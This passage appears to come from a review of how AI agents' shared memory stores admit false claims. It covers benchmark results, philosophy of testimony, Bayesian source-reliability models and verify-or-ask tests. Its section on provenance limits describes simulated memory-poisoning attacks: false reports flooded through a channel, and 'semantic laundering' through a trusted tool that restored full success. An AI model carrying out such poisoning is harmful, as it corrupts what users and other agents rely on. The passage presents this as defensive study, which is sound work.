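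Independent agreement can still be good evidence. Outside the benchmark, credible sources that work separately will agree on a truth more often than on any particular falsehood. In these trials, however, the two models used for the comparison were given as many independently supported falsehoods as independently supported truths, so independent support could not indicate truth. The test shows that a rule that only counts sources offers no protection when independent sources agree on a falsehood.

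Real systems would also struggle to record which claims are copies. The benchmark's software logs which stored claims an agent has read, but not which one it is restating, so the rules had to rely on agents to declare this. When every claim was stored, Llama's agents submitted 735 false claims in 100 trials, compared with 56 to 81 for the other models. Most of Llama's false claims were restatements that cited no source.

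### Reading the store and writing it back

Agents could read a false claim, restate it and take the growing agreement as confirmation. Li and colleagues tested part of this loop by stopping the agents from reading the store in the 60 basic trials, while the final model could still read it.

| | Claude, reading on | Claude, reading off | Qwen, reading on | Qwen, reading off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
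| Claims proposed per trial | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False claims stored, all trials | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Trials with a false final answer | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

When Claude's agents could not read the store, they made about three quarters fewer proposals, but the number of false claims stored hardly changed. The false claims had come from the documents, and letting the agents read the store mainly added repetition.

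The result is less reassuring than it looks, because these trials used the rule that stores everything. A false claim entered the store the first time an agent proposed it, so repeating it could not make it more likely to get in. If a rule required several supporting reports before storing a claim, restatements might supply them. Li and colleagues say this has not been tested.

The facts in the benchmark were invented, so the agents also had no correct beliefs to lose. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, studied agents that did have correct beliefs. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a discussion in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer. In another condition, the system condensed the discussion into a summary of its conclusions, and the model answered later with only that summary as background.

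| Model | Errors when alone | Errors after the discussion | Errors later, from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 36.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 28.7% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 50.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 68.9% | 57.5% |

All 13 models made more errors after a discussion in which every other agent supported the same wrong answer. When they answered from the summary, 12 still made more errors than they had alone, and GPT-5 made fewer. Giving the other agents distinct roles, such as an expert who endorses the false answer, raised the error rate just after the discussion to 41.6% for GPT-5 and 74.8% for Qwen3-235B. The other agents' unanimity made this a harsh test, and newer models have replaced most of the 13.

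So an agent can give up a correct belief because others agree on a false one, and then keep the false belief in its memory. If it later submits that belief to a shared store, a gate will count it as one more source unless the summary still records which discussion it came from.

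## Testimony and the reliability of sources

Agreement among independent reports can make them more credible only if they already have some credibility. Philosophers have debated where that initial credibility comes from in their work on testimony, which covers whatever people learn by being told. If a designer makes a system trust sources to the extent that their reports fit its stored beliefs, the system can end up distrusting the honest sources that could correct its false beliefs.

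### Whether trust has to be earned

In 1748, David Hume argued that people have reason to believe witnesses only because experience has shown that witnesses' reports usually match the facts. On this view, which philosophers call reductionism, testimony is evidence just as smoke is evidence of fire. In 1994, Elizabeth Fricker defended a more modest version, on which a hearer needs grounds for thinking that the particular speaker is honest and competent on the subject, but doesn't have to show that people in general are reliable.

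Non-reductionists hold that a person may accept a report unless there is reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that a child who believed nobody without evidence could never learn from others. C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that Hume's appeal to experience is circular. Each person has checked only a tiny part of what others have told them, so the experience Hume appeals to must be mostly other people's, which we know about through testimony. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and that a hearer is therefore entitled to accept it unless there is a stronger reason not to.

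Coady's objection is good against Hume but weaker against Fricker, because someone can rely on testimony for most of what they know about the world and still want evidence about a particular stranger.

If a new driver reports that the north bridge is closed, a reductionist gate would keep the message out until the agent had evidence that this driver's reports are usually right. A non-reductionist gate would admit the message at once unless the agent had a reason for doubt, such as a conflicting camera reading or a history of false reports from the same driver. The contradiction test is a crude non-reductionist gate because it admits any message that doesn't contradict what is already in the store.

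Which gate does better depends on who sends the messages. If 95% of the messages from the company's own drivers are true, admitting them all leaves 5% contamination. The same policy on a public web form where half the messages are false leaves 50%. *Reliability of testimonial norms in scientific communities* (2014) observes that several debates about testimony stem from worries about how reliable such rules are, but that philosophers had not studied how their reliability varies with the community. Burge's argument is also weaker for messages written by software, because a language model can produce an intelligible report about a bridge that nobody has looked at.

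In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) consider it reasonable to assume that what people say is more often true than not, because communication would otherwise not be worthwhile. This assumption justifies a little initial trust in a stranger, which evidence can then raise or lower.

### A source of unknown reliability

One of the models they examine, by Bovens and Hartmann, treats reliability as uncertain. A reliable source asserts a claim exactly when it is true. An unreliable source asserts it with a probability of 0.5, whatever the facts. The agent's trust, $t$, is the probability it gives to the source being reliable, and $h$ is the probability it gives to the claim before the report. After the source asserts the claim, the two probabilities become

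$$P(\text{claim})=\frac{h\left(t+\tfrac12(1-t)\right)}{ht+\tfrac12(1-t)},\qquad P(\text{reliable})=\frac{ht}{ht+\tfrac12(1-t)}$$

With trust of 0.5 at the start, one report has the following effects.

| Probability of the claim before the report | Probability of the claim afterwards | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The report makes the claim more probable in every row, with a likelihood ratio of 3. A reliable source asserts the claim with probability $h$, the chance that the claim is true, and an unreliable one asserts it with probability 0.5. The report therefore raises trust in the source when $h$ is above 0.5 and lowers it when $h$ is below 0.5. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* reports that people similarly judge sources to be less reliable when they find their claims implausible.

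Because $h$ comes from the agent's own beliefs, errors in those beliefs can make it misjudge sources. Suppose an honest driver reports five unrelated facts, all true, but old errors in the agent's stored beliefs lead it to give each a probability of 20%. Each report multiplies the odds that the driver is reliable by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If a careless source makes five false claims that the same errors lead the agent to consider 80% likely, each claim multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by 1.6.

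| Reports so far | Trust in the honest driver | Confidence in the driver's latest claim (true) | Trust in the careless source | Confidence in its latest claim (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 43% | 62% | 92% |
| 2 | 14% | 31% | 72% | 94% |
| 3 | 6% | 25% | 80% | 96% |
| 4 | 2% | 22% | 87% | 97% |
| 5 | 1% | 21% | 91% | 98% |

By the fifth report, the driver's word hardly affects what the agent believes. The agent also discounts the driver's earlier reports, so the probability of the first claim falls back from 43% to 21%. The agent applies Bayes's theorem correctly at every step, and only its starting probabilities are wrong. It takes several errors to do this much harm. If the driver had made one report that the agent considered 20% likely and three that it considered 80% likely, the agent's trust in the driver would have ended at 62%.

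Updating one report at a time can add errors. Suppose an agent gives a 20% probability that the bridge is closed. A source then says that it is closed, and later says that it was open at that same moment. No reliable source in this model could make both reports, so trust in the source should fall to zero and the probability of closure should return to 20%. But an agent that keeps only its latest figures for closure and trust, and treats them as independent, raises its trust from 29% to 31% after the contradiction and ends with a 29% probability of closure. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, it ends with trust of 20% and a 26% probability of closure. Merdes and colleagues attribute such order effects to the shortcut's assumption of independence, which fails because a report makes the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source dependent on each other. An agent that logs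 every report can avoid the error by recalculating from the beginning.

### Groups that judge sources by what they say

Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, studied the loop between belief and trust in groups. In Olsson's model, a source may have any degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong, and the agent spreads its probability over all of them. If the average of that spread is $E$, a report changes the probability of the claim from $P$ to

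$$\frac{EP}{EP+(1-E)(1-P)}$$

Once $E$ drops below one half, a report lowers the probability of its own claim. For example, suppose an agent starts with an average of 67%, with the same spread as in several later simulations, and again hears true reports on unrelated matters, each making a claim it considers 20% likely. The first three reports lower the average to 58%, 50% and then 43%. The fourth, though also true, lowers the probability of its claim from 20% to 16%. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes an experiment in which people similarly believed a claim less after an unreliable source had asserted it.

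The members of Olsson's groups try to answer a yes-or-no question, and each receives reports from an outside source and from other members. Communication splits the groups into opposing camps under various plausible conditions, even though every member updates by Bayes's theorem.

In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) compared Olsson's agents with agents that always assume a source is right 66% of the time, to isolate the effect of judging sources by content. They ran networks of 30, 60 and 90 agents for 50 rounds. Each agent also had a "shadow" that received the same outside evidence but never communicated.

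Updating trust made surprisingly little difference to accuracy, but it increased polarisation. Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarised when one member was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another was more than 99.9% sure that it was false. Shadows sometimes polarised when they updated their trust, but never when their trust was fixed. Communication had a larger effect and polarised even groups with fixed trust. Together, communication and updating trust could increase polarisation by more than the sum of their separate effects, and polarisation grew with the size of the network.

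In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) found that groups that updated their trust approached the truth faster at first than groups with fixed trust. When outside reports were right 66% of the time, however, the fixed-trust groups later overtook them. Some of the updating groups had settled into stable camps, whose members could treat an opponent's report as support for their own view because they considered the opponent usually wrong.

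Merdes and colleagues tested single agents that each received ten reports from one source. Agents that updated their trust in the source were about as accurate as those that did not. None of them did well with a source that was usually wrong, because they began by trusting it and its consistent reports gave them no reason to stop. When told how often claims of this kind are true, Olsson's agent estimated the source's reliability better, but its accuracy improved only to a limited extent. If such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the agent almost ignored the reports, and with a very reliable source this made it less accurate than an agent without the background knowledge.

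There is some dispute about why the agents polarise. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel blamed the model's neglect of higher-order evidence. In *Why Bayesian agents polarize*, Olsson answers that adding such evidence in the way they propose doesn't prevent polarisation. Olsson argues that agents polarise because they judge sources by whether their reports are expected, while allowing that a source may be systematically biased. The shadows support this account, since only those that judged sources this way polarised. But the groups with fixed trust show that this is not the only cause. Their members treated one another's reports as independent, so like-minded neighbours could keep confirming each other.

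### Agreement as a sign of reliability

Agreement from other sources can sometimes restore an agent's trust in an honest source. Suppose the agent puts the probability of a closure at 20% and trusts each of three independent drivers at 50%. When the first driver reports a closure, the agent's trust in that driver falls to 29%. If a second driver reports the same thing, trust in each of the two rises to 46%, and after a third matching report, trust in all three is 58%. The probability of a closure is 43% after the first report, 69% after the second and 87% after the third. This works only if the agent keeps the first report despite doubting it and the drivers really are independent.

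Olsson and Schubert argued in 2007 that coherence can be "reliability conducive" even though it is not truth-conducive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they found that greater coherence, on some measures, makes it more probable that the sources are reliable, at least in a standard case. The two-witness model behind Olsson's impossibility theorem, in which an unreliable witness asserts a claim with its prior probability $h$, shows how this works. Two matching reports change the trust in each witness from $r$ to

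$$\frac{r\left(r+(1-r)h\right)}{r^2+(1-r^2)h}$$

| Prior probability of the claim | Shogenji's measure | Trust afterwards if r = 10% | Trust afterwards if r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 17% | 85% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 12% | 68% |

For any $r$ between 0 and 1, this trust falls as $h$ rises. Agreement on a less probable claim, which Shogenji's measure rates as more coherent, therefore always justifies more trust in the witnesses. But the more coherent testimony can still be less likely to be true. With initial trust of 10%, the claim that was less probable at the start ended at a probability of 33%, and the other at 45%.

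Schubert proved in 2012 that no coherence measure indicates reliability in general. For example, which of the sets $S$ and $S'$ from the Bovens–Hartmann theorem leads to more trust in its sources depends on how much they were trusted at the start. Suppose three independent sources report the claims in each set, and unreliable sources assert their claims half the time. If trust in each source starts at 67%, it ends at 67.3% for $S$ and 66.7% for $S'$. If it starts at 11%, it ends at 8.5% for $S$ and 8.7% for $S'$. No ranking of the two sets by coherence alone can be right in both cases. Though the differences are small, they confirm that agreement is useful for adjusting trust but cannot replace a starting estimate.

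### Checking sources against outcomes

The most direct way to estimate a source's reliability is to compare its past reports with what turned out to be true. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) calls this outcome-based updating, as opposed to expectation-based updating. Manufacturers evaluate pregnancy tests this way. The delivery agent could compare a driver's reports with the recorded positions of vans. If the driver reported a closure on 12 of the 20 days when vans could not cross and on 16 of the 80 days when they could, the estimated rates are 60% and 20%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.

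The agent's estimate of the likelihood ratio need not be exact. Hahn and colleagues point out that an agent with plenty of independent evidence will still reach the truth if it is right about whether each report counts for or against the claim. An agent that estimates the ratio at 1.5 when it is 3 needs more reports to get there. If it estimates the ratio at below 1, more reports move it further from the truth.

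Track records don't help with a source's first report, or with a one-off event whose outcome nobody learns. Von Sydow and colleagues raise the deeper question of what justifies the method in treating outcomes as certain. For example, nobody observes a pregnancy directly, only a growing belly and later a baby. They answer that an untested instrument still differs in an obvious practical way from an outcome that everyone can check. An agent has to get the outcomes from outside its belief store. If it marks a driver's report as false because it conflicts with the store, it is again judging the report by its own expectations. It should also check a sample of the claims it rejected, or it will never discover that it distrusts a good source.

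When a source has no track record, a designer can judge it by its type. However, the source-type rule that Li and colleagues tested failed when a false document carried an official label.

### Limits on confidence set by provenance

Bayesian updating did well in Pranav Singh's *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, but this depended on confident speakers being right. In invented histories where confident speakers were right, it found the current fact every time, compared with 67% for keeping the latest claim and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. Where the false statement was the confident one, Bayesian updating was always wrong.

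An attacker can easily write confidently, and the system gave false claims in an authoritative style an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh therefore limited the reliability of reports from each channel according to the channel's provenance. A report's reliability is the lower of this limit and the score for its wording, so confident wording cannot raise it above the limit. Singh then simulated an attacker who sends false reports through a channel with a limit of 0.2, against a belief that rests on four trusted reports. The table gives the share of 400 trials in which the attack succeeded.

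| How the memory decides | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest claim wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability limited by provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The protection holds for limits up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. This is because of the update rule, which gives a report with reliability $r$ a likelihood ratio of $r/(1-r)$ when a fact has two possible values. At 0.2 the ratio is 0.25, so each false report makes the agent more confident in the original belief. At 0.6 it is 1.5, so enough false reports will overturn that belief. For example, if each of the four trusted reports has a ratio of 9, it takes 22 false ones to outweigh them.

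The same rule also weakens honest sources, because a true correction from a channel with a low limit counts as evidence against the claim it supports. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a limit of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% in the noisiest histories. Treating reports from such a channel as no evidence would stop the flood equally well, without turning honest corrections into evidence for the error.

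An attacker can also get around the limit by passing a false claim through a tool that the agent trusts, a form of semantic laundering. This brought the attack's success rate back to 100%. The rate fell to 0% when the simulation carried the original channel's limit along with the claim, but Singh did not build the tracking that a real system would need. The limits were also given in advance, so someone still has to make a sound judgement about which channels deserve trust before the method can enforce it.

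### Checking the world or asking the user

An agent that doubts a claim can also look for better evidence before storing it. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, tested whether language models recognise when to do so. Each of their 70 main test cases gives a candidate claim and a later situation in which it might matter. The model has four options:

- store the claim, such as a user's statement that they always prefer dark mode
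- use it only for the present task, such as a citation style for one report
- check an outside source, such as a restaurant's hours a month after the agent learned them
- ask the user, for instance when "like last time" could refer to several documents

Checking and asking the user are separate options because sources have authority over different subjects. The user can settle what they meant, but not whether a restaurant has changed its hours. This fits Fricker's requirement that a speaker be competent on the subject.

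The table shows results when the models had only definitions of the options, when they also had five rules for choosing between them, and when they had tools to call instead of labels. The two middle columns show how many of the 18 cases that needed a check and the 12 that needed a question the models identified with the added rules.

| Model | Correct, definitions only | Correct, added rules | Needed checks identified | Needed questions identified | Correct, calling a tool |
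|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 86% | 94% | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 84% | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 63% | 94% | 8% | 34% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 63% | 73% | 89% | 25% | 16% |

The models were better at identifying when to check than when to ask in all 12 combinations of model and labelling prompt, but the difference was statistically significant in only three, none of them with Claude. Some of their success at identifying when to check came from choosing to check too often. When the prompt gave only definitions, Haiku identified 94% of the cases that needed a check, but fewer than half of the checks it chose were needed.

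Choosing the right label did not ensure that Gemma took the right action. When it had to call a tool, it wrote to memory in 41 of the 70 cases, checked a source once and never asked the user. The tool prompt also differed in wording and left out the five rules, so the switch from labels to tool calls may not be the only cause.

The benchmark has other limits. Its correct answers follow a cautious policy that prefers the weaker commitment in a tie, and Li, Yao and Zheng did not test whether that policy is best. A model could score 80% by recognising the category of each case and choosing that category's most common answer. The models also chose actions without carrying them out, so the study cannot show whether checking and asking would leave fewer false claims in memory.

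An agent can also wait to verify a claim until it needs it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives the example of a shipping address that a user supplied sixty days ago. Nothing contradicts the address, and the agent's confidence in it is 0.72. Whether to verify it depends on the action and the consequences of a mistake. If a check takes two minutes and a wrong address on a draft takes one minute to fix, the check isn't worth making. If the agent is about to send a laptop to that address, a 28% chance of error is far too high.

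An agent with a limited number of checks also has to choose which memories to examine. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Nakayashiki in which agents concentrated their checks on memories that supported their existing plan. When an unchecked memory stated an outdated constraint, the agents followed it in about three out of four episodes. A policy that always checked the critical memory removed most of these errors with the same number of checks, but it relied on the experimenter's knowledge of which memory was critical.
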